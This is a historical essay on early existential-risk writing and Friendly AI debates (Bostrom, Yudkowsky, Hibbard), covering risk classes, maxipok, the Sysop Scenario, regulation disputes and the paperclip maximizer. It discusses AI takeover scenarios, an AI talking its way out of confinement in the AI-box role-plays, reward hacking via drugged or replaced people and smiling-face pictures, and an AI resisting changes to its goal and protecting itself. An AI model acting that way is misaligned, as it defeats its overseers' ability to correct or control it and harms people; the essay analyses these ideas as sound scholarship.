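| Bang, fourth of eleven | People mistakenly give a superintelligence goals that lead it to destroy humanity | Less likely than deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, more likely than an engineered germ |
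| Footnote to the crunches | A badly programmed superintelligence holds humanity back forever | A shriek, unless the machine is too limited to count as posthuman |
| Shriek, first of four | A human mind copied to a computer improves itself rapidly and stops others from following | Substantial probability |
| Shriek, second of four | A badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals | Substantial probability |
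| Shriek, third of four | A small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals | A shriek if the group's values are narrow enough |
| Footnote to the shrieks | People lose a conventional war against robots of about human ability | Extremely small probability |
| Whimper, first of three | Machine minds evolve quickly, and competition removes what people value | A weighty concern for long-term strategy |
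| Policy section | An early superintelligence helps people deal with other dangers | Desirable |

Bostrom's example under the fourth bang is a short version of Yudkowsky's Riemann machine. Bostrom explained the failure as the result of people mistakenly promoting a subgoal to a supergoal.

Yudkowsky attributed a fatal error in a superintelligence's goals to extreme stupidity, and in 1998 Bostrom had found it hard to imagine why anyone would build a superintelligence whose only goal was park benches. By 2001 Bostrom was treating such an error as an ordinary mistake, and as a more likely cause of extinction than a doomsday virus. He gave no reason for the change but referred readers to Yudkowsky's draft for more analysis.

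This example does not fit the definition of a bang very well. A bang ends all intelligent life that originated on Earth, but a superintelligence built on Earth would itself be such life, so its survival would mean that not all of it had ended. In his footnote to the crunches, Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could count as a form of posthumanity. A machine that killed everyone and kept running would then be a shriek. This may be why badly programmed superintelligence appears under both bangs and shrieks. Programmers would have to avoid the same error in both cases, but anyone who adds up the probabilities of the classes could count it twice.

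Bostrom dismissed a war with robots in one sentence, and elsewhere in the paper he gave a general reason to distrust such stories, the "good-story bias". People judge what is plausible partly by the films they have seen, and films tend to feature enemies that heroes can fight. Sudden extinction makes a poor plot, so people may underestimate how likely it is.

Bostrom gave his longest argument for the first whimper, in an appendix. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve much faster than people. Those that spent resources on "hobbies", Bostrom's term for anything they valued that was not productive, would lose ground to those that did not. Unless somebody enforced property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists would eventually die out, and the survivors might not even be conscious. A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing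 everyone else, but then it would lose ground to societies that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only reliable protection might be a singleton, a power with no rivals, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

This remedy looks much like two of his other disasters. A stable world government that stops progress is a crunch, and one that allows only a small part of what a posthuman world could contain is a shriek. A singleton could prevent the slow loss of human values or immediately cause a permanent loss, depending on who controls it and what they want.

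### The 25% estimate

Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame and showed no calculation. He explained that one could in principle estimate the probability of each disaster, add them up and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success, but he ranked the disasters within each class without assigning them probabilities.

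Bostrom also considered indirect evidence about existential risk. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilizations, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. If that step is still ahead, most civilizations like ours probably destroy themselves. But he thought it could easily lie in the past, for instance in the origin of the first replicating molecules, so the lack of visible aliens is weak evidence about humanity's prospects. Humanity's long survival isn't very reassuring either, because even if disasters sterilize nearly every planet like Earth, people could only find themselves on one that had escaped.

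He drew a gloomier conclusion from his simulation argument. If many civilizations reach a posthuman stage and run large numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people would far outnumber the originals, and we should expect to be among them. Anyone who denies that we are probably simulated must accept that civilizations like ours almost never become posthuman, or that posthumans almost never run such simulations. The argument raises the probability of some bad futures, but neither it nor anything else in the paper produces a figure of 25%.

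Other writers' estimates are hard to compare with Bostrom's, which had no time limit and also included disasters that leave people alive. Bostrom (2009) reported that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of failing to survive the next five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of surviving the 21st century at no better than 50%.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), a revision of the earlier work, described estimates of 10 to 20% existential risk this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question. It also cited the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The Stern Review used the 0.1% rate to calculate how much to discount future benefits, so the rate is weak evidence about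 the actual danger.

In 2002 Bostrom argued that existential risk would deserve very serious attention even if its probability were only about 1%, because so much was at stake.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's rule for choosing between actions was to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He called it maxipok. In symbols, a person should choose the action *a* that gives the highest value of

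1 − P(existential disaster | a)

Maxipok ignores every other difference between outcomes. It would favor a project that reduced the probability of disaster from 25% to 24% over one that ended world hunger but left that probability at 25%. Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, because people have other moral aims, but he thought it would keep them from wasting effort on "feel-good projects".

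He distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. A physical catastrophe that started in a distant galaxy could in theory destroy the Earth at any moment, so the worst case is extinction whatever people do. Under maximin, everyone should therefore enjoy themselves while they can.

The 2013 revision contains an explicit calculation of the stakes. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, the future could contain

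10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The arithmetic is correct, but the result assumes that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and that creating a life is worth as much as preserving one. Bostrom stated both assumptions and said he was using a simplified theory. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist could still care a great deal about extinction, because it would kill everyone now alive, but they would not get numbers this large.

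### The order of inventions

Bostrom doubted that governments could stop any technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on replicators that can survive outdoors could be fatal. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, for example, vaccines and sensors should come before new weapons.

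He accepted the use of force in the most extreme cases. His example came from nanotechnology. If a country refused to join an international system for controlling molecular assemblers, and its refusal would probably lead to existential catastrophe, he thought other countries would have a duty to intervene, even with a preemptive strike. He didn't propose the same treatment for AI.

He wanted superintelligence early, and it seemed better to him to develop it before nanotechnology. He argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever they did. Once they had it, it could advise them on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive replicators and a working defense. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence, except perhaps by making it easier to upload human minds.

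The argument's weak point is its assumption that waiting would not make superintelligence safer. To see how much depends on this, suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk of disaster whenever it arrives, nanotechnology carries a 20% risk if it comes first, and a safe superintelligence would eliminate the nanotechnology risk.

| Order | Chance of survival | Risk of disaster |
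|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 0.70 | 30% |
| Nanotechnology first, no progress on AI safety | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 44% |
| Nanotechnology first, AI risk reduced to 10% in the meantime | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | 28% |

Bostrom's order is clearly better if there is no progress on safety during the delay, but slightly worse if there is enough. He had no estimate of how much safety research could achieve, and in 2001 there was hardly any such research to base one on.

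### The term in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky's book contains one of the earliest uses of "existential risk" by anyone other than Bostrom. Early in the policy chapter, Yudkowsky called AI an existential risk and quoted Bostrom's definition. He added that most forms of unfriendly AI would be bangs, and that "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth on Bostrom's list of eleven bangs. He thought many people would have trouble naming two or three existential risks and might not be emotionally prepared to think about them.

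He worried that someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable will choose badly between them. Such a person might prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with an "alleged" 5% chance of facing no risk at all, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first option has a hope of complete safety, but its total risk is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5%

The alternative is more than four times safer. The chance of escape would have to be about 78%, rather than 5%, for the first option to be better. Yudkowsky didn't mention maxipok, but this reasoning follows the same rule.

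He later applied the argument to Joy's proposal to relinquish dangerous technologies. Even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, he argued, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of small groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". These developers would be the least likely to care about Friendliness. A ban would also hinder the open exchange of ideas about how to make AI safe. He opposed regulation partly because he expected Congress to choose rules that sounded strict and were easy to check, such as unbreakable Asimov laws, which he thought would not work.

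These are reasons to think a failed ban would make things worse, but they don't show that it would raise the risk from 20% to 90%. If it raised the risk only to 21%, the two options would be almost equally risky, since 95% of 21% is just under 20%. The example therefore shows only that people should compare total risks. The case against relinquishment depends on the separate argument about who would ignore a ban, and Yudkowsky did not estimate how much risk they would add.

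He agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, for much the same reason. Unlike Bostrom, he gave an argument against waiting. As computers improve, building an AI takes less skill, but making one Friendly takes as much understanding as before. The longer people wait, the more projects will be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe, and with enough computing power somebody might create one by accident.

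This is a good objection to simply letting time pass. But during a delay, people can come to understand Friendliness better as well as build more powerful computers. Yudkowsky expected to improve his theory "with time and experience", and a delay would have given him more of both.

### Did the term narrow the discussion?

The new category excluded many severe harms. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, moderate global warming and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He did not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an existential risk either. He wrote that even the worst disasters of the past, including the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". By the same test, an AI that ruined millions of livelihoods or kept a dictator in power for a decade would not qualify.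 Neither would Finney's "social shear" if the people left behind could later catch up.

Bostrom insisted that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable. But under his maxipok rule, a recoverable harm matters only if it changes the probability of an unrecoverable one, so anyone who followed the rule closely would have little reason to study recoverable harms for their own sake.

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, Beard and Torres (2024) argue that sorting disasters by their main cause works only when a small number of fairly simple causal paths lead to disaster. A list with separate entries for nuclear war, disease and superintelligence encourages people to look for a separate remedy for each. It is less useful for a crisis in which several of them make one another worse.

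In other ways, Bostrom greatly widened the discussion. According to the same history, earlier work had mostly dealt with particular threats and concentrated on extinction and the collapse of civilization. Bostrom added permanent stagnation, permanent tyranny and the slow loss of what people value. An AI with a worthless goal, an unnamed curiosity on the Extropians list, now belonged to two of his classes of risk. He also listed the possibility that a few people would control a superintelligence that worked exactly as they intended, a danger easily left out of a catalogue of failed Friendliness.

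Bostrom's definition excluded recoverable harms, but he included stagnation, tyranny and lost values. Readers were mainly responsible for the neglect of these three, because most did not take up his wider list. Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk so far had focused exclusively on extinction. Yudkowsky's book is an early example, because it quotes only the general definition and the definition of a bang.

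The most contentious addition was technological arrest, the possibility that people never reach a posthuman world. Bostrom concluded that without technology the chance of avoiding an existential disaster would be zero, because the failure to develop it would itself be one. This partly answers Joy's case for relinquishment by definition, since relinquishment that permanently prevented posthumanity would count as an existential disaster. A temporary ban would not, and Bostrom himself wanted to delay some technologies.

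Bostrom also considered whether a desirable future must include most of the people then alive. If so, a smooth transition that took eighty years would count as a shriek, because nearly all of them would be dead by the end of it. About 150,000 people were dying every day. He left the question open, but it shows how much the meaning of "existential risk" depends on what someone considers a desirable future.

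### The posthuman standard

Beard and Torres object that the concept grew out of a particular vision of the future. They argue that Bostrom's paper rests on transhumanism and on a form of utilitarianism that seeks to maximize total well-being. On this view, if the future could hold enormous numbers of greatly enhanced people, whatever prevents that future is a catastrophe. They see a problem in this because much of the danger comes from the technologies that such a future requires.

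The 2002 definitions support the objection. A crunch is a failure to become posthuman, a shriek is the wrong kind of posthumanity, and a whimper is the decay of a posthuman civilization. People might live in peace and comfort for hundreds of millions of years, with roughly the bodies and minds they have now and no way of becoming anything else. Many people would call that a success, but Bostrom's system would class it as a crunch, along with a permanent return to the Stone Age.

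The best reply is that the general definition mentions only "potential", without saying what the potential is for. Bangs do not depend on posthumanity, since someone can reject every transhumanist aim and still want to prevent extinction. In 2013 Bostrom rewrote the classes, replacing "posthuman" with "technological maturity", which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible.

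| 2002 | 2013 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | The disaster no longer has to be sudden, but must come before technological maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity |
| Shriek | Flawed realization | Maturity comes, but in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can repair |
| Whimper | Split between flawed realization and subsequent ruination | Loss through evolution usually counts as flawed from the start; hostile aliens ruin a future that began well |

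He also enlarged the grid to five levels of scope and three of severity. The larger grid separated disasters that affect everyone alive from those that affect nearly all future generations, and only the second kind could be existential.

The revision gives reasons for preventing existential catastrophe that don't depend on utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams thought people owe some loyalty to the shared project of humanity's future. Others might want to respect the wishes of people now alive, or to pass on what earlier generations left them. Bostrom added that people may be badly mistaken about what is valuable, so they should preserve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. He also conceded that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition, since it might prevent a worse one.

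*Democratising Risk*, a chapter in the same anthology as Beard and Torres's history, argues that scholars in this field should be open about their moral and empirical assumptions. The 2013 paper does fairly well by that standard. Bostrom stated the theory of value behind his calculation and acknowledged that flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on value judgments. He also warned that people could use speculative risks to justify aggression or oppressive security agencies. He had given that danger much less attention in 2002, when he defended preemptive strikes.

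The reply works well for extinction but only partly for stagnation. Technological maturity still includes the ability to colonize space, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds, which is close to what transhumanists hoped for. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature might be an existential catastrophe. The argument from uncertainty is a reason not to close off these options too early, but it doesn't show that a good life without them would be a disaster.

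Bostrom conceded that a civilization can count as mature without using every advanced technology, as long as it could develop and use them quickly if it decided to. People who knew how to build a superintelligence but chose never to build one would therefore not be stagnating. They might still be wasting most of their potential, which would make their future a flawed realization, though by Bostrom's account that depends on what they ought to value.

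## 2002 to 2003: disputes over regulation, speed and control

In March 2000 Yudkowsky began predicting a friendly superintelligence with no rivals, the kind of singleton Bostrom later considered. Subscribers to both lists argued about it until he gave up defending it in December 2001. The argument about who should control AI resumed on SL4 in May 2003, when Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics.

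### The Sysop Scenario

A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. In the Sysop Scenario, a Friendly superintelligence plays this role for all the matter in the Solar System, and later for all of human space. Yudkowsky wrote in *Creating Friendly AI* that the AI would first develop nanotechnology, then let everyone choose between staying on Earth and uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People could do what they liked with their own matter unless they harmed someone else. For example, anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

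Yudkowsky thought a world of many independent superintelligences could go wrong in two ways. If defense is stronger than attack, a cruel ruler could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody could break in to help. If attack is stronger, a single aggressor is enough to start a ruinous war, and sooner or later there will be one. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If each new superintelligence had a 1% chance of being an aggressor (an invented figure), the chance of having no aggressors would be about 37% among the first hundred and under 1% among the first five hundred.

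In an earlier version of the argument, from March 2000, Yudkowsky imagined a thousand people who each want to become a superintelligence. They could hardly all finish at the same moment, so he expected them to fight, each with a 0.1% chance of winning. He argued that a trusted Sysop might have only a 30% chance of working, but that this was 300 times better. He gave no basis for the 30%, and the 0.1% depends on the fight having one winner and no alliance holding. When another subscriber suggested fleeing to another star or relying on mutual deterrence, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can outrun a superintelligence and that deterrence would not work on one.

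### Objections to a single operator

Leitl wanted technical details, such as how one mind could govern places so far apart that signals take hours or years to travel between them. Yudkowsky replied that the parts of such a mind would be as unlikely to disagree about their goals as about arithmetic. Other critics worried more about what would happen if the Sysop went wrong.

Yudkowsky had asked for one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. In March 2001 Jim Fehlinger suggested leaving as an example. He argued that a Sysop would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the people it protected, and that over a very long time it might change in ways nobody had foreseen. Yudkowsky replied that people could leave, and that a Friendly superintelligence would give up the role if the arrangement failed. His reply dealt with a bad arrangement run by a sound AI,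 but Fehlinger had asked about an AI that had itself gone wrong. Such an AI might not notice the failure or let anyone leave.

In August 2001 Brian Atkins, who also spoke for the Singularity Institute, asked what stable outcome there could be except a Sysop or total death. Sandberg rejected the choice and compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everybody wants. He argued that an AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the rest of society, and would have to grow whenever society became more complex. Either growth would have to stop or society would spend most of its resources watching itself. Sandberg preferred a changing world in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures, though he admitted that this was messy and hard to analyze.

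A participant in the same thread disputed Sandberg's argument about information. A Sysop that only prevented violence would need to know much less than one that planned everyone's life. But to stop people from torturing simulated minds, it would have to inspect what every powerful computer was doing, so much of Sandberg's objection would still apply. Sandberg also objected that the Sysop's supporters assumed some technologies are instantly devastating. If people can survive the first disasters and learn from them, the case for a single ruler is much weaker.

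In September 2000 Yudkowsky had written that such power was too much for any human group, even the whole population of the planet. He would trust an AI with it because he thought evolution had made people prone to abusing power, and an AI would have no such tendency. This is a fair answer to the fear of a corrupt Sysop, but it doesn't help if the AI fails to correct an error in its goals, because nobody else would have the power to do so.

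By December 2001 the complaints were political. Robert Bradbury, another subscriber, wrote of "overlords" who would grant favors. Broderick suggested gentler names such as Custodian and Steward but still found the idea offensive. Yudkowsky replied that humans have a phobia of minds, and that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere could be as dependable as a law of physics. But the same day he told the Extropians list to consider the scenario "junked". His view of its merits had not changed, but he thought a substantial minority of people would always see the Sysop as a tribal chief, and he insisted that Friendly AI did not depend on it.

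The next day on SL4, Jeff Bone doubted that anyone could define a perfect universe in a way that everybody would accept. Atkins had said that the institute was building a seed mind that would choose for itself what to become, and that the purpose of a Sysop was to create the most perfect universe possible. Bone pointed to the effect of security fears on civil liberties since 11 September, but still called the institute's plan the best available. Yudkowsky had stopped defending the Sysop, but any Friendly superintelligence, whatever it was called, would have to decide how much safety to impose on people who disagreed about it.

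He also argued against relying on confinement. In 2002 he played an AI in the two role-plays listed in *AI-Box Experiments*, and that July he confirmed that he had talked his way out both times.

### The case against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*

In 2003, Hibbard mainly criticized the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky expected Congress to choose the wrong rules and doubted that anyone could enforce the right ones. An inspector can check that a nanomachine encrypts its blueprint, so that any copying error scrambles it. Checking whether programmers have been honest with themselves about what they are teaching an AI is much harder. He compared requiring such honesty to passing a law that programmers must write modular code, meaning code in clean, separate parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write something that looked modular but probably wasn't.

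He also considered a review board of distinguished scientists. Even a board that knew less than the best researchers could be useful if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board. But the board would also impose its ideas on all the other projects, and he expected that to do more harm than good. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, and on informal pressure from people who understood the theory.

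The same chapter describes the weakness of this plan. Yudkowsky expected that, with enough computing power, a project that skipped Friendliness would finish first. He thought humanity might get through this with ten leading projects but not with a hundred, and that people could only hope every competent project chose Friendliness. Regulation would be most useful in this situation, if anyone could make it work.

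He dismissed Joy's relinquishment proposal because it required more unity than humanity has, and invited its supporters to try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He thought people kept proposing relinquishment because they felt a need to do something about a threat, even if it made the threat worse.

His own policy was "selective support", which means choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and helping to develop it. His example was the Singularity Institute. Even one donor or researcher can help a little this way, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its supporters have enough power to pass it. Selective support can help a careful project get ahead, but it doesn't slow down careless ones.

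### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. He thought the dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. They would run on $5 billion computers, and the owners of these computers would choose the AIs' values, which would be profit for companies and political and military power for governments. In his view, well-meaning researchers could not prevent this, because they would publish or sell their ideas or work for hire, or a government would seize their research. Hibbard concluded that only a strong public movement could force companies and governments to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to enforce it.

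He expected researchers to resist. He had seen SL4 members resist when they discussed testimony to Congress. That testimony was probably from the 9 April hearing at which Kurzweil was a witness, recorded in the House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003).

Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself. Yudkowsky conceded the next day that his theory was incomplete and said he was working on it. But he saw no chance of forcing people to build a Friendly AI if they opposed the idea.

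He conceded nothing on politics, arguing that there was nothing to fight over. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, so the real danger is an accident. He argued that anyone who knows how to give an AI a chosen set of values also knows how to give it values that represent the whole species. He found it hard to believe that such a person would do something "small and mean" instead. In his view, anyone with less understanding who tried to build a selfish AI would get something they hadn't asked for and would die along with everybody else.

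The warning to the less skilled is a serious argument that gives even selfish people a reason to be careful. The claim about the skilled is much weaker. Yudkowsky supported it by saying that anyone who deeply understands the Prisoner's Dilemma can nearly always find a way to cooperate. In that puzzle, each of two people gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Understanding the puzzle does not remove the gain from betrayal. Hibbard had also pointed out that organizations can hire skilled people, and Yudkowsky answered only that he himself was not for sale at any price.

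### A draft law

On 26 May Hibbard set out three possible policies. Governments could prohibit AI (as Joy wanted), allow it without regulation (as the institute and most SL4 members wanted), or allow it and regulate it. He thought prohibition would fail because people would want the benefits and outlaws would build AI anyway. He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe close to 1, and he expected voters to demand action once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence. But he did not want rules yet, because he thought real machine intelligence was decades away and regulation before a breakthrough would be counterproductive.

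Some list members thought government employees were too stupid to understand AI designs. Hibbard replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to convince regulators that their systems were safe. Others thought rules would hold back only the projects that obeyed them. Hibbard answered that illegal projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on a federal budget of $2.3 trillion. He had no good answer about countries that refused to regulate, and called this "a disturbing problem".

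The same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said every previous advocate of regulation had failed to do this. Hibbard posted a draft three days later.

| Part of the draft | Terms |
|---|---|
| Machines covered | Any machine that learns, meaning that its responses change over time, and can perform at least N operations a second; Hibbard's guess for N was 10¹⁵ |
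| Required goal | Human happiness as the only initial value, which the machine recognizes from faces, voices and body language |
| Exemptions | Ordinary learning programs that need more power, case by case and with inspection |
| Strict version | Only a government project may develop such machines, with several designs competing inside it |
| Looser version | Outside projects may get licenses but must accept inspectors in their design teams |
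| Chips | Those above a thousandth or ten-thousandth of N stop working in large clusters without a certificate, or go only to inspected centers |
| Other countries | Treaties against military use, and inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| End date | The Singularity, when safe AIs take over the problem |

Hibbard admitted he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement and listed ways the plan could fail. For example, the threshold would be 10,000 times too high if somebody reached human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations a second. Still, the draft was as specific as Yudkowsky had requested. In the parts of Yudkowsky's reply that Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky attacked the required goal and didn't discuss the licenses, inspectors or chips.

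### Why happiness could be a fatal goal

As Hibbard quotes him, Yudkowsky thought an AI could satisfy the goal with a drug that keeps people euphoric, or with "quintillions" of tiny mannequins. He thought the AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people, or confident of winning a fight with them.

Yudkowsky explained the mechanism more fully when the argument resumed in 2006. Trainers show a machine examples of happy and unhappy people, and it finds a rule that sorts most of them correctly. Many rules would do this, including some that also classify a microscopic picture of a smiling face as a happy person. A young AI can't fill the galaxy with such pictures, so the trainers never get to correct this mistake. Once it is a superintelligence, it can look for whatever scores highest under its rule. That may be an enormous number of these pictures, whose total score would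 far outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard replied in 2003 that any truly intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom and friends. As an example of a simple value, he gave the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, which had never tempted him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. The example works against him, because a recording would be enough if he valued only the sound. He rejected the recording because he cared about his wife, but his draft did not require the AI to care about anything except signs of happiness.

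In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to satisfy given values, with one type of neural network. He also thought that pictures too crude to fool a person could not fool a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that an AI is its code and does not read that code as an instruction to be interpreted by working out what the programmer meant. If its rule counts the pictures, he argued, the AI is making no mistake by its own standards.

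In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that the proposal was flawed because the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the claim about smiling faces was wrong, but said his admission made it moot. The error he admitted is closer to Yudkowsky's example of the drug than to the mannequins.

This outcome supports Yudkowsky's fear of bad rules, because the draft would have required every powerful AI to have the same faulty goal. It does not undermine the rest of the draft, since a government can license projects, inspect them and control chips without prescribing a goal.

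### Goertzel on speed

In a post on 23 May 2003, which Hibbard quoted, Goertzel suggested that the two sides differed mainly about speed. Much of what the institute said applied to a hard takeoff, while Hibbard's safeguards applied to a soft one.

| Step | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A project builds an AI that can improve itself | It becomes a superintelligence in weeks or hours | It improves over years or decades |
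| The public finds out | Too late to matter | Early enough to put pressure on politicians |
| Governments respond | Only rules already in force can help, and their authors had no such AI to study | They can inspect, learn from accidents and revise the rules |
| Rivals respond | They have no time to catch up | They catch up, and many AIs exist together |
| What decides the outcome | The first AI's goals and its programmers' skill | The aims of the owners, and the laws that restrain them |

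Both men accepted much of this. On 10 May Yudkowsky had written that he was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", meaning a hard takeoff, and that he might dismiss disputes over slower systems as ordinary politics. Hibbard agreed that regulation would come too late in a fast enough takeoff, but he expected a slow one because he thought machines would need a lot of experience before they could use their intelligence well. His plan depended on a slow takeoff because he wanted to wait for a breakthrough before regulating.

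In May 2001 Yudkowsky had called slower scenarios "silly", describing a human-level AI that stays at about the same level for the next fifty years. This description left out everything between a few weeks and fifty years. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, replied that a slower Singularity would probably be much better for humanity and deserved more consideration. In 2003 Goertzel forecast a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

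The two sides' views on takeoff speed explain why they disagreed about institutions, but not the whole dispute. A hard takeoff makes Hibbard's worry about selfish organizations more serious, because if the first AI decides everything, its owner's intentions matter even more. Yudkowsky avoided this problem only by assuming that nobody selfish could succeed. A soft takeoff would not make happiness a safe goal or ensure that legislators understood how AI works. Goertzel remained unconvinced by the institute's argument. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), he wrote that it made sense if one accepted its premises, including a probable hard takeoff, but he did not accept them.

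### Competence and consent

The exchange grew harsher when it turned to voters. On 21 May 2003 Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra, so it made no sense to trust the public with AI. Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard called this contempt for ordinary people and said it reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He warned that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising people cause misery when they get power.

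Atkins and Yudkowsky were arguing about competence. Hibbard had a partial answer, since voters don't design nuclear reactors but still decide, through their representatives, whether anyone may build one. He also argued that people who want a safe Singularity for humanity should respect humanity enough to ask for its consent. Yudkowsky's closest reply was that a true Friendly AI would represent the species rather than any one person or civilization, an idea he developed in 2004 as extrapolated volition. But an AI could represent people accurately without anyone having asked them whether they wanted it, and Yudkowsky did not answer Hibbard on that point.

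Yudkowsky now calls for a global ban on superintelligence, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who recalls him proposing a Sysop to an audience of five in about 2001. Such a ban is close to the relinquishment he once thought practically impossible, and governments would have to enforce it.

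## 2003 to 2004: the paperclip example and the problem of choosing goals

On 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians list a message about hostile AIs. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky mentioned it in passing and did not present it as a new idea.

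### Dating the example

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence with the same goal, which would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change it. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's post is nearly five months older than the first public copy of the paper. But people usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before the post appeared. He cited two of Yudkowsky's works but did not credit anyone for the paperclip example.

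In 2018, on the writer Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky said of the example's origin, "As far as I know, it's me." He also remembers sending one of the lists a fuller message about losing control of an AI's goals. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, and apparently nobody has. If he sent it before March 2003, a search of the public archives should find it, unless it went to a private address or used a word other than "paperclip". If he sent it later, it may be among the missing Extropians posts from 2003. In that case he did write the message, but it was not the first appearance of the example.

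On 15 February 2004, in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, Yudkowsky (2004) was already arguing with another SL4 subscriber, Keith Henson, about an AI that turns everything in sight into paperclips. Neither man explained the example. Members could have picked it up in the SL4 chat room, where Bostrom had been a guest the previous September. Searches of the archives can miss early discussions like the February one, and one search dated the first SL4 discussion of the example to June 2004.

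An early version of the LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom with the example. Later versions credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then Yudkowsky's post. On the surviving evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to mention paperclips in public. But in 1998 Bostrom had described a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches, so the idea of a powerful mind devoted to a dull manufactured object is at least five years older than the paperclips. Nobody has established whether either man took the paperclips from the other.

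### From a silly goal to a dead planet

In an undated later article, Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defined the AI's goal exactly. Its utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, is proportional to

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

where n is the number of paperclips that ever exist and each t is the number of seconds that one of them lasts. One paperclip that lasts a thousand seconds counts as much as a thousand that last one second each. The formula has no term for people, or for whether anyone has paper to clip.

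The argument that such an AI would be deadly has two steps. The first is that intelligence does not determine goals. This claim is now called the orthogonality thesis, after Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which held that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A more intelligent paperclip maximizer is better at predicting which action will raise U, but better predictions give it no reason to replace U.

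The argument also relies on Yudkowsky's 2001 point about convergent subgoals, that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. The paperclip maximizer can therefore kill everyone without hostility, because leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

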